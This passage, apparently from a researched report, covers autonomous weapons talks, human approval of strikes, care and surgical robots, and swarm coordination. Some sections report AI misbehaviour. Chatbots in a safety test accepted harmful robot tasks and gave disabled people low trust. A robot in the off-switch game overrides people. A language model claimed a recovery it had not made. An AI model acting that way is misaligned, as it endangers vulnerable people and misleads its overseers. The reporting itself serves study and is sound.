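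The two sides are closer on this point than their speeches suggest. The American directive already requires limits on time and area that match the commander's intentions, and the ICRC proposes similar limits. The two sides differ more on whether to ban weapons that target people and whether the rules should be binding.

### The Geneva compromise of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that also covers mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

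For the review conference of 16–20 November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a binding agreement that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict others. About 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

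The talks ended early on Saturday 21 November. The parties agreed to spend two years developing an instrument, and a group of government experts will recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations at the UN General Assembly in October. Stop Killer Robots called the result a "watered-down mandate".

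The major military powers have agreed for the first time to help write a text, but any of them can still refuse to make it binding in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. That would free them from the consensus rule, but the countries with the most advanced weapons might not sign.

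### When approval takes seconds

Both the Pentagon's assurance and many of the proposed rules rely on a person to approve the attack. In principle this is the strongest form of human control, but it may provide very little control if the person has only a few seconds to decide and no information except what the machine provides.

There is little public evidence on how long people take to approve strikes, or how often they refuse. Drivers' takeover times are only a loose guide, because braking for an obvious hazard is much easier than judging whether a man with a long object is a fighter and whether anyone else is in the building.

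Human control also depends on how many decisions a person has to make. An officer who receives 20 proposed targets an hour has three minutes for each. If better software proposes 200, the officer has 18 seconds. According to NDTV, the US military expects in its new doctrine that AI will shorten the time between detecting and attacking a target and "increase the tempo of operations". One operator may also have to supervise several drones at once. In both cases, the person may face the "impossible task" that Bainbridge described in industrial plants.

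A person who approves an attack within seconds can still have control over it. A pilot who has watched a tank for ten minutes has a good deal of control, even if confirming the attack takes one second. Someone who receives a map coordinate labelled "command post" and thinks about it for 30 seconds may have almost none. Approval gives people more control if they have a source of information other than the machine's own, have time to use it and can refuse without being punished for slowness.

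Suppose a system proposes 100 targets and ten are mistakes. A careful reviewer might catch eight of the ten, while a hurried one approves everything. In both cases, the military can truthfully report that a human approved every strike. An army could find out which kind of reviewer it has by mixing in some proposals it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewer approves. The records that the Senate committee wants would help investigators after an accident, but they would show little about how carefully reviewers checked the proposals unless they included refusals and the time spent on each decision.

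A slower, more deliberate human decision does not guarantee the right target either. Weeks before the doctrine changed, the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school that killed an estimated 120 children. The school was next to a naval base in the Iranian city of Minab. Public reports do not establish what part AI played, if any. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation might help prevent mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anything odd for a person to review. Such a flag would help only if the reviewer had time to look again.

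## How much autonomy do robots have in care and medicine?

Most surgical robots on sale have no autonomy. The surgeon makes every movement at a console, and the robot copies it with small instruments inside the patient. Robots in care homes and hospital corridors often move about by themselves, but staff make most decisions about people.

The person closest to a medical or care robot may be under anaesthetic, have dementia or lack training, unlike an officer who approves an air strike. Somebody else therefore often has to control the robot on that person's behalf.

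### Care robots by what they do to a person

The term "care robot" covers machines that have little in common, so it helps to sort them by what they do to a person.

| What it does | Example | What the machine does by itself | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries supplies | TUG, a cart that takes meals, linen and medicines through hospitals | Finds its way and avoids obstacles | Staff choose the load and the destination |
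| Monitors | Wall-mounted radar that detects falls | Raises an alarm | Staff decide whether to go and what to do |
| Keeps company | Paro, a robotic seal | Responds to touch and voice | Staff decide whom to offer it to |
| Lifts | Robear, a Japanese research prototype from 2015 | Supports the person's weight | A carer decides on each lift |
| Feeds | Obi, a robotic arm with a spoon | Scoops up food and brings it to the mouth | The person eating chooses the dish and the moment; staff decide which foods are safe |
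| Operates | Da Vinci, a surgical robot | Copies and steadies the surgeon's movements | The surgeon decides everything |

How autonomous a robot is says little about how dangerous it is. A delivery cart navigates on its own, but the worst it will usually do is bump into someone. A lifting robot that moves only when a carer tells it to can still drop the person it is holding. An emergency stop doesn't help much, because it could leave a frail person hanging in the air.

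Monitoring devices may reduce residents' privacy the most, although they can't hurt anyone by moving. Perlo and colleagues point out that a mobile robot can gather much more information than a fixed camera or microphone. A resident can avoid a camera in the lounge by going to her room, but a robot with a camera could follow her there.

### Levels of surgical autonomy

The usual scale for surgical robots comes from a 2017 article by Yang, Cambias and colleagues. It has six levels:

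| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon makes every movement, by hand or through a console. |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or limits the movement. |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The surgeon chooses a task, such as a row of stitches, and the robot carries it out. |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan and carries it out once the surgeon approves. |
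| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions while a doctor supervises. |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs a whole operation without a person. |

Most commercial systems are still at level 0, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review. Surgeons performed about 3.15 million procedures with da Vinci robots in 2025, a figure cited in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026).

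A robot's appearance does not show its level of autonomy. In an experiment published in July 2026, surgeons in California used two humanoid robots to remove gallbladders from live pigs. The surgeons controlled every movement from a console, according to The Next Web's *Humanoid robots just removed organs from live animals for the first time*, so these robots were also at level 0. The research paper, *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026), concludes that engineers still have to solve key technical problems before hospitals could use such robots.

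According to the 2026 review, the camera is a natural place to introduce autonomy, because a robot that holds it relieves the surgical team of routine work and leaves medical judgment to the surgeon. *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* describes a system that controlled the view throughout complete operations on living subjects. Compared with human assistance, it gave a better view and was associated with a lower reported workload. Camera mistakes are also fairly harmless, because the surgeon notices at once if the picture drifts and can stop cutting.

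### The gallbladder experiment

Surgeons in the United States remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. They first have to clip and cut the duct and artery attached to each one. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a da Vinci robot to do this step by itself, using pig gallbladders outside the body.

The software has a planner and a movement policy, like the household robots described earlier. Every three seconds, the planner processes the five latest images from the endoscope (a camera on a tube) and produces an instruction such as "place second clip on left tube". The movement policy turns the instruction into about two seconds of motion. If the planner detects a problem, it sends a correction instead, such as moving one gripper away from the camera. The instructions are in plain language, so a surgeon can correct them by voice.

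To collect training data, people drove the robot through the 17 steps of the task on 34 gallbladders, for about 17 hours in total. According to the team's project page, *SRT-H* (2025), operators made some of the mistakes in these recordings on purpose. They would miss a grasp or misalign the grippers and then recover, so that the model had examples of how to correct mistakes.

The robot then completed all 17 steps on eight new gallbladders without human intervention, although people loaded clips and changed tools while it paused. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the robot was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon but moved less, and more smoothly.

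Eight successes out of eight is a good result, but eight operations are too few to show that failures are rare. A robot that fails in 31% of operations has about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

The planner also made mistakes. It chose the right next step 97% of the time, correctly judged whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, and picked the right correction 70% of the time. With a decision every three seconds, 95% accuracy means about one wrong judgment a minute. The robot probably still succeeded because most of these mistakes were easy to repair a few seconds later. In one video, the clip applier moves toward both tubes at once, and a new instruction redirects it to one of them. A cut through the wrong tube would be much harder to repair, so the planner's accuracy just before a cut matters more than its average accuracy.

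According to ZME Science, a Johns Hopkins researcher told the Guardian that the team had done "really a full procedure". Kim and colleagues use the more modest term "step-level autonomy", which seems fairer, because someone would still have to reach the gallbladder through the abdomen and detach it from the liver. The robot also didn't have to deal with breathing or real bleeding. The team simulated blood with red dye, which had not appeared in training, and reports that the robot still performed well.

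### Operations on living animals

Robots had operated on living animals before. Yee and colleagues mention STAR, a research robot that joined sections of intestine using markers and hand-engineered planning software. Another team's robot learned three surgical assistant tasks in simulation, including holding tissue aside, and then performed them in a live animal.

Yee and colleagues trained software to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They recorded a surgeon's demonstrations without a robot by attaching motion sensors to ordinary hand-held instruments. After training on 849 recordings from four rabbits, the software controlled two robot arms in operations on four other rabbits.

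A surgeon placed the instruments, could take over at any moment, and pressed a key to tell the software which of four phases it was in (approach, lift, approach with the cutter, cut). The software completed the operation in three of the four rabbits. In the fourth, a safety limit on the joints stopped a robot arm when the surgeon handed over control, before the software had moved anything, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week of observation.

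The software was meant to recognise the four phases by itself, but its classification matched the surgeon's only 24.6% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Although the robot could make the cut, the software could not identify when to make it. This is roughly level 2 on the surgical scale, and Yee and colleagues don't claim full autonomy.

The surgeon had very little time to correct a movement. The software was in control for 15 to 34 seconds per animal, and the electric current that cuts the tissue was on for 3 to 5 of those seconds. Drivers in the takeover experiments took an average of 2.72 seconds to react, by which time a 3-second burn would be nearly over. A surgeon who is waiting for trouble will be quicker, but the checks required before the current could flow gave better protection. The software had to request the current strongly enough and twice in a row, the cutting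 jaws had to be closed, the system had to be armed, and an operator's interlock had to allow it.

In the team's simulator tests, the version of the software that copied the surgeon's movements most accurately was also the most dangerous, so a hospital that compared only accuracy scores would have chosen it. As the researchers let more of the image-processing network adapt to the surgical recordings, the average copying error fell from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained more than 10 millimetres away from its entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

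### Chatbots in everyday robot roles

A surgical robot performs a narrow task with a surgeon watching, while a home-care robot may have to accept spoken requests from anyone in the room. Many developers want a language model to interpret those requests. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested whether such models would refuse harmful requests. The scenarios included helping an older adult at home, according to Carnegie Mellon's announcement (Lindahl, 2025).

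The safety test used the December 2023 versions of four chatbots: Google's Gemini, Microsoft's CoPilot, ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, and HuggingChat running Llama 2. The prompt described the model as controlling a robot with arms, a vision system and a voice. It then asked the model to rate each task on a list as acceptable or unacceptable, and to rate its feasibility. The list included 31 harmful tasks, some described only by their physical steps.

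A model failed if it accepted even one harmful task, and all four models failed. HuggingChat accepted ten, ChatGPT eight, Gemini three and CoPilot one. The wording of the task made a large difference. Every model rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes.

The only harmful task that all four accepted was moving someone's mobility aid, such as a wheelchair or cane, out of reach without permission. Carers often move wheelchairs out of the way, so the instruction resembles ordinary tidying, but it would strand a person who can't walk without the aid. A runtime safety filter that looks for collisions or excessive force wouldn't catch this, because the robot could move the aid slowly and gently without touching anyone.

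These tests used no physical robot, and Azeem and colleagues ran each prompt only once. The models are three years old, so their failure counts are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 would fail. The wheelchair example remains more useful, because even a very capable model can't tell from the instruction alone whether the owner agreed.

Azeem and colleagues also found that the models made fewer errors when asked whether each task was acceptable as well as feasible. They misjudged about an eighth of all tasks, including harmless ones, compared with about a fifth when asked only about feasibility. This change to the prompt is easy to make, but the error rate is still far too high for a robot alone with a vulnerable person.

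### What ISO 13482 requires

Azeem wants AI systems that direct robots around vulnerable people to meet standards at least as high as those for new medical devices or drugs. The main existing standard for care robots is ISO 13482. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servants, machines that physically assist a person's movements, and machines that carry people. It requires manufacturers to identify their robot's hazards, remove what they can through design, add protective measures against the others and warn users about any remaining risk. The hazards include harmful contact, instability and wrong decisions by the robot.

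In mid-2026, the second edition of ISO's safety standard for personal care robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft in the approval phase, so the 2014 edition was still in force. The draft changes "personal care robots" in the title to "service robots" and extends the scope to commercial uses. It bases its safety requirements on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people, and it excludes industrial and medical robots.

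The new edition may also be narrower, since an earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for transporting people. If the final text doesn't add any, a manufacturer whose robot carries residents from bed to bathroom will probably have to look elsewhere for safety rules.

A standard of this kind can make contact safe without establishing whether the resident wants to be touched. Most of the studies in Sárosi's review of humanoid safety also concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to social and ethical questions.

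### When a resident says no

Someone who works next to a factory robot usually knows what it is doing and can stop it. A patient under anaesthetic relies on a surgeon to monitor the robot and stop it if necessary, and has normally agreed to the operation beforehand. A resident with dementia who is alone with a robot at night may have nobody close enough to help and may not remember agreeing to its use.

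A robot that treated every refusal as final would sometimes abandon people who need help, but one that ignored refusals from confused people would be intolerable to live with. The right response also depends on what the person is refusing. If a resident doesn't want a song or a chat, the robot should go away. If she refuses her heart tablets, it shouldn't insist, but it should tell a nurse. If she shouts "stop" while a machine is lifting her, the machine should lower her gently, because stopping at once would leave her in the air.

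In England, under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, a person's capacity to make a decision depends on the decision and the time. She may be able to choose her lunch but not to weigh the risks of an operation, and an unwise choice does not by itself prove that she lacks capacity. Many people with dementia also become more confused towards evening, so agreement in the morning is weak evidence of consent at night.

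Giving the robot better judgment may not solve the problem. In the off-switch game, a very confident robot had reason to ignore a person who was wrong just 2% of the time. Someone with dementia may well be wrong more often. A robot that reasoned this way would regularly overrule them, and more often as it became more confident.

The robot's estimate of her reliability may also be biased. In another test by Azeem and colleagues, a version of GPT-3.5 assigned low trust to people described as blind, mute or paralysed. The test concerned a factory robot and was based on research that proposed using such trust scores to decide how much weight to give a person's commands. In a care home, the same bias would make the robot least responsive to the people who depend on it most. It is probably safer to fix some rules in advance, such as that a refusal of touch always counts, and to pass doubtful cases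 to a nurse.

Suppose a woman with dementia, who broke her hip last winter, gets out of bed at three in the morning. The robot in her room offers help, and she tells it to leave. The nurse is two minutes away.

If the robot leaves and tells nobody, she may fall and lie on the floor until breakfast. If it blocks her way, it is restraining her, and she may fall while trying to get round it. It can hardly catch her safely, particularly if it is a humanoid that could fall on top of her. The best response is probably to back away to the door, turn on a low light, call the nurse and tell the woman it has done so. She can judge whether she wants a machine beside her bed, so the robot obeys her on that. It overrules her only by calling the nurse, who may find that she just wanted the toilet.

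The right response depends on the details. If the woman is steady on her feet and knows where she is, the call is an intrusion, because adults don't normally have to report their trips to the toilet. She may have told staff, when she was clear-headed, that she would rather risk a fall than have someone with her at night. The robot should not have to work out how far that wish still applies. Staff can discuss it with her and her family, set the robot to match, and ask her again as her condition changes.

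Calls also take the nurse's time. If 30 residents each get up twice during a ten-hour night, a robot that reports it every time makes 60 calls, or one every ten minutes. If each visit takes five minutes, the nurse spends half the night answering calls. Staff can cut this to one hour by limiting calls to the six residents most likely to fall, but someone must be responsible for that decision because it leaves the other 24 with less protection.

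### Human contact, independence and staff shortages

The strongest objection to care robots is that they may replace human contact. A resident with few visitors may have her longest conversation of the day while a carer washes and dresses her. If a machine takes over the washing and the home then employs fewer carers, she loses that conversation. Care robots also raise concerns about dignity. Some people would feel they were being handled like an object if a robot lifted them, and a resident who believes that a robotic seal is alive has arguably been deceived, even if it comforts her.

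However, a robot can give people back some independence. Someone who can't lift a spoon can use a feeding arm to eat without waiting for a carer. Many people might also prefer a machine's help in the bathroom to a stranger's, as long as it doesn't record them. In a home that is short of staff, there may be no carer available at three in the morning, so comparing a robot with an attentive carer who has plenty of time makes the present system look better than it is.

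Staff shortages are a reason to use robots only if the robots save work. Azeem and colleagues cite research by Wright, who found that robots designed to reduce the workload in elder care increased it in practice and left workers less skilled. This could happen when a machine takes a long time to set up and put away. Two carers who lift someone by hand in three minutes use six minutes of working time between them. One carer who spends eight minutes fetching a machine, strapping the person in and putting it away uses more, though the machine may well protect her back. Setup is less of a problem for a camera robot in an operating theatre, because it can stay at the table for the whole operation.

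Even if a robot saves time, residents benefit only if staff spend some of that time with them. The robot's settings also affect how much control residents have. A resident who triggers each bite from a feeding arm herself decides how fast to eat, but if the home programs the arm to finish every meal in 15 minutes, she has less say than she would with a carer who notices when she turns her head away.

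## How do many coordinated machines differ from a single agent?

A feeding arm, a surgical robot and a guided drone each have one body, so anyone who wants to inspect or stop one knows where to find it. A hundred drones may follow a plan held in one of them or in a computer on the ground, or they may have no overall plan. Groups can also fail in ways that a single machine can't, even if every member works as its designers intended.

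### Who holds the plan

Under central coordination, one computer collects all the information, makes the plan and sends each machine its orders. In a hierarchy, a leader passes orders down through intermediate machines, and sensor readings travel up the same way. In a fully distributed group, such as a swarm, machines coordinate only with their neighbours.

| | Central | Hierarchical | Fully distributed |
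|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the plan | One computer | The leader, with parts of it at each level | Nobody; each machine has only its own rules |
| A link fails | One machine gets no orders | A whole branch may get no orders until it reconnects | Often little happens, unless the group splits in two |
| The leader fails | The group has no plan | Another machine takes over, if the design allows it | There is no leader to lose |
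| What a person can inspect | The whole plan, in one place | The leader's plan and the orders at each level | The rules and each machine's state, but no plan |

Central plans are the easiest to design and check, but the whole group depends on the centre. An enemy who hits the only command post can paralyse every machine, which helps explain why the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wants robot teams that divide decisions among their members, according to Spider's Web's *Rój dronów ma myśleć. Nie trzeba będzie sterować każdym dronem z osobna*.

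Distributed swarms avoid this weakness but are hard to design, because engineers must write rules for individual robots that produce the behaviour they want from the group. Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms*, say that even experienced researchers often need lengthy trial and error. Their compromise is a hierarchy that the robots form by themselves. One robot becomes the "brain" and sets the goals, but it exchanges messages only with the robots directly below it. If it fails, the nearest robot replaces it and continues the mission. The team tested this with up to 12 real flying and driving robots and up to 250 simulated ones. In one mission, the group had to find two openings in a wall and go through the larger one, which it did in every trial.

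Combining distributed and hierarchical control can also be faster than using either alone. In *Trade-offs of Dynamic Control Structure in Human-swarm Systems*, Kelly, Soorati and colleagues (2024) simulated 25 robots that had to find and observe events in a square 100 metres wide. The median wait before a robot reached an event was 42.1 seconds with distributed control and 34.0 seconds with a hierarchy. It fell to 26.4 seconds when robots formed hierarchies only where many events were happening and otherwise acted alone. The simulation ignored collisions, so real robots would probably be slower.

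### How machines agree without a leader

Machines without a leader still have to agree on things such as a direction, a speed or a place to meet. In the simplest method, each machine repeatedly compares its value with its neighbours' values and adds a fraction of the differences to its own:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \varepsilon \sum_{j \in N_i} (x_j - x_i)$$

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the value that machine *i* holds, *N<sub>i</sub>* is the set of its neighbours and *ε* is the fraction. *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray, 2007) gives a general theory of such rules, including the effects of delays and failed links.

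Suppose three delivery robots standing in a line have to agree on a meeting point along a wall. The middle robot exchanges messages with both others, but the outer two can't reach each other. They start by proposing 0, 3 and 9 metres. Each robot then adds up the differences between its neighbours' proposals and its own, and changes its proposal by a third of the total. The first robot's only difference is +3, so it changes its proposal from 0 to 1. The middle robot's differences are −3 and +6, which add up to 3, so it goes from 3 to 4. The last robot's only difference is −6, so it goes from 9 to 7.

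| Round | All three work | The third is stuck at 9 | The link to the third is cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 3, 9 | 0, 3 and 9 |
| 1 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 2 and 9 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4.7, 9 | 1.3, 1.7 and 9 |
| 10 | 3.9, 4, 4.1 | 6.6, 7.5, 9 | 1.5, 1.5 and 9 |
| In the end | 4, 4, 4 | 9, 9, 9 | 1.5, 1.5 and 9 |

When everything works, the robot at one end of a link loses whatever the robot at the other end gains. The total therefore stays at 12, and the robots can only settle on the average, 4.

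A single robot stuck on one value pulls all the others to that value, because it influences them but never adjusts to them. Adding a thousand healthy robots would slow this down but wouldn't prevent it.

After the link to the third robot is cut, the first two meet at 1.5 metres and the third stays at 9. Someone inspecting either of the first two would find that it agrees exactly with its only remaining neighbour. Brief interruptions do less harm. According to *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025), the robots still reach agreement if the links that work at some point in each period together connect the whole group, and if there is a limit on how long the periods can be.

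*Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) describes one defence against a stuck robot, in which every machine ignores the most extreme values it receives. A robot whose neighbours report 2, 3, 5, 6 and 90 would drop the 2 and the 90 and use the rest. This requires more links than a sparse group may have. In the line of three, the middle robot has only two neighbours and would ignore both.

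### When a machine sends different answers to different neighbours

A stuck robot at least sends everyone the same value. A robot with a damaged radio, or one that an attacker has captured, might report 9 to one neighbour and 0 to another. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, proved how many machines a group needs to cope with this. Without signed messages, reaching agreement despite *f* members that may do anything at all requires

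$$n \geq 3f + 1$$

members in total. One faulty machine therefore requires a group of at least four, and ten require at least 31.

Three machines can't guarantee agreement if one of them may be faulty. Suppose a leader sends "go" to follower A, and follower B reports to A that the leader sent "stop". Either the leader sent conflicting orders or B is misreporting, and A can't determine which. A has to go, because it must obey the leader if the leader is working correctly. B must obey the order it received for the same reason. So if a faulty leader did send "go" to A and "stop" to B, the two working followers do opposite things. With a third follower, each follower can take a majority vote among three reports of the order.

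The number of messages the voting method needs grows quickly. It takes 9 messages for four machines if one is faulty, 156 for seven if two are, and 3,609 for ten if three are. The method also assumes that every message arrives, which is optimistic for radios on moving robots. Lamport and colleagues showed that accepting a rough answer doesn't help, since agreeing on a time of attack to within ten minutes is just as hard as agreeing exactly.

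Unforgeable signatures remove the limit, because B can no longer invent an order from the leader. They are probably the best protection for a swarm that might come under attack. But a signature only shows who sent a message, so a robot with a broken sensor will still send wrong readings with a valid signature.

### How simple rules produce group behaviour

Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, describe ten small wheeled robots that travel together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot follows three rules:

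- If another robot or an obstacle is too close, turn away.
- If 2.5 seconds pass without such a turn, head for the estimated centre of the group.
- While the beacon's light is reaching you, keep slightly further from the others.

The robots have no rule for going to the beacon, and each can detect only whether the beacon's light is reaching it, not where the beacon is. The robots at the front block the light for those behind, so only the front ones keep the larger distance. This small difference makes the whole group drift towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute. It takes at least five robots, and groups of two or three with the same program don't reach the beacon.

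A test of one robot would therefore miss the group's most important behaviour, and it can miss dangerous behaviour in the same way. If the fraction in the agreement rule is 1/2, two machines agree after one step and three in a line settle within a few rounds. But if four machines exchange messages only with a fifth in the middle, the group can become unstable. When the middle machine starts at 0 and the others at 5, it jumps to 10, then to −5, then to 17.5, and the swings keep growing. This happens even though no machine has a fault and all five run the program that worked for two and three.

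*Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), a survey of ways to prove that robots will behave correctly, notes that each field test or simulation covers only one instance of a swarm's behaviour. Even a mathematical proof for a swarm of a given size may not hold if a robot joins or leaves.

### Does distribution always add robustness?

The usual argument for swarms, that no single failure can stop them, holds when any robot can do the job alone. If each robot independently has a 10% chance of failing, a swarm of three then succeeds 99.9% of the time. But if the job needs all three robots, the swarm succeeds only 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 90% for one robot working alone.

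Bjerknes and Winfield tested the claim by making some of their robots fail on purpose. They measured how long the rest took to leave the failed robots behind, with ten runs for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Average time |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 s |
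| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 s, in the six runs that succeeded |

A robot that can't move but keeps signalling still counts as a member of the group, so the others keep turning back towards it, whereas a dead robot is just an obstacle. With two of these partly failed robots, the swarm broke down completely in four runs out of ten, and in the others as many as three healthy robots stayed behind. The times varied a lot between runs, but the difference between dead and partly failed robots is large.

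More robots can make this worse. In the model that Bjerknes and Winfield built from these results, a larger swarm is slower and has further to go, so recovery takes about 88 seconds for every robot in the group. If each robot fails on average once in eight hours (28,800 seconds), the number of new failures during one recovery is roughly

$$N \times \frac{88N}{28{,}800} \approx \frac{N^2}{330}$$

The model assumes that a swarm can survive the failure of a tenth of its members. A swarm of ten robots has 0.3 new failures on average and can survive one. A swarm of forty has nearly five on average but can survive only four, and the model puts its reliability at about 50%. The model extends results from ten robots to much larger groups, so the exact size at which a swarm fails is uncertain. But one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that distribution always helps.

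Other swarms cope much better when robots fail. In the simulations in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), robots collected resources, mostly independently, and the group generally coped with individual failures. Some breakdowns even helped, because robots that stopped outside a narrow corridor reduced the traffic in it. Groups did not cope when too few working robots were left or when members depended on a failed one.

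Spreading a task across many robots protects well against robots that break down separately and stop communicating. It protects poorly against robots that keep sending misleading signals, and not at all against a fault that every robot shares.

### Stopping a swarm

A command to stop a swarm has to reach every member. If each of 100 drones has a 99% chance of receiving it, the chance that all 100 receive it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Sending the command three times raises this to 99.99% if the losses are independent, but they often aren't, since a drone behind a building may miss all three.

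The person who sent the command also has to find out whether it worked. In the hierarchies that Kelly and colleagues simulated, each robot passes a list of its followers upwards, so the robot at the top could check that every robot is accounted for. A distributed swarm may have no such list, and without one, nobody can be sure after 98 drones have landed whether the swarm had 98 or 100.

Switching off the lead robot may not stop the group. In the system that Zhu and colleagues built, another robot would take over and carry on, as it should after a breakdown. To stop the group, a person has to keep the leader running long enough to pass the stop command down to the others.

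If the robots use the agreement rule to set their speed, a person can slow them all by fixing one robot's speed at zero. Anyone who captures a single robot can do the same. The others take time to slow down. In the example with the robot stuck at 9, the other two needed 17 rounds to come within 1 of its value.

A machine needs a standing rule for when it loses contact, such as hovering for ten seconds after the last message and then landing. Lamport and colleagues included such a rule in their voting method, where a general who receives no order retreats. If delivery drones land when they lose contact, anyone with a jammer can bring down a swarm of them. Armed forces want attack drones to carry on instead, which means that jamming removes human control over them.

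Stopping some machines can also endanger the rest. If four robots are carrying a wardrobe and only two of them stop, they may drop it. One solution is to set the stopping time in the command, say five seconds after it is sent, so that robots that receive it late still stop with the others. At 1.5 m/s, the group will travel another 7.5 metres before it stops, so a delayed stop doesn't suit every emergency.

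The kind of stop also matters, because a category 2 stop leaves a robot motionless with its power on, much like the half-failed robots that held back the Bjerknes and Winfield swarm. A robot that stops in such a group should probably also stop signalling, or send its neighbours a message to leave it behind.

### One fault in a whole fleet

The cars in a fleet can fail together because they share servers and staff as well as software. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go driverless taxis stopped at once in Wuhan, some in the middle lanes of ring roads. According to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), the police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours and that China suspended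 new permits for autonomous driving nationwide a few weeks later.

Average failure rates don't show the danger of many machines failing together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping on a given evening. If the failures are independent, about one car stops each evening and a tow truck can deal with it. If they all come from a shared server, no cars stop on most evenings, but all 1,000 stop together about once every three years. Both fleets average one stopped car per evening, but only the simultaneous failure can block ambulances across a city.

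Cars that rely on the same remote staff can also fail together when too few staff are available. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across part of the city. Waymo designed its taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they successfully crossed more than 7,000 of them. But the taxis sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker first, and so many requests came at once that the answers were late, according to Aaj News' *Waymo’s outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*. Dozens of cars stopped in the street. Requesting confirmation is a sensible rule for one uncertain car, but the power cut gave hundreds of cars the same reason to do it. A city official later complained that emergency workers had to move the taxis.

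Sharing software also makes mistakes easier to correct, because one update can change how every car in a fleet drives, which isn't possible with human drivers. Fortune reported that Texas officials documented at least 19 cases in one school year of Waymo cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and that the company responded with a software recall in December 2025.

### Failures between machines that work properly

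Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide failures among AI systems into three kinds according to what the systems are trying to achieve:

| Failure | What happens | A possible example with machines |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | They share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together | Two cars make way for an ambulance and block it |
| Conflict | They have different goals and reach a result that is worse than necessary | Two companies' delivery robots meet in an alley and neither reverses |
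| Collusion | They cooperate when people want them to compete | Two taxi fleets learn to keep fares high |

They also list seven conditions that can lead to such failures: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback, lack of trust, abilities or goals that appear only in the group, and new opportunities for attackers. Network effects include faults shared across a fleet, since many AI systems run on a few similar models.

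Hammond and colleagues demonstrated miscoordination with two language models that had to make way for emergency vehicles. They trained one to pull over to the right, following American rules, and the other to the left, following Indian ones. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for the same models without this training. The experiment made a clash very likely, so its failure rate doesn't estimate how often real cars would clash. But each model did what it was trained to do, and both would probably have passed if tested separately.

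Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. They are less optimistic about conflict and collusion, where greater ability may make the results worse.

### Robots coordinated by language models

Recent experiments partly support the prediction about miscoordination. *MAGMA-Bench* (2026) compared tasks for one robot with tasks for several. A small model trained for the purpose succeeded 67.6% of the time with one robot but only 11.4% with several. For GPT-6.1-SOL, the number of robots made almost no difference (73.5% and 74.3%). However, GPT-6.1-SOL successfully resumed suspended work only 57.1% of the time, and the small model never did. A person who pauses a team of robots therefore can't count on the team to finish the job afterwards.

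Physical devices cause other difficulties. In *Words to World* (2026), language models operated several devices at once. GPT-6 failed mainly at avoiding collisions, and Claude Opus 5 mainly at coordinating the devices and ordering their actions. The models also had to deal with surprises while building with LEGO. One model declared that it had recovered from a problem but still planned to place parts on a support that was no longer there.

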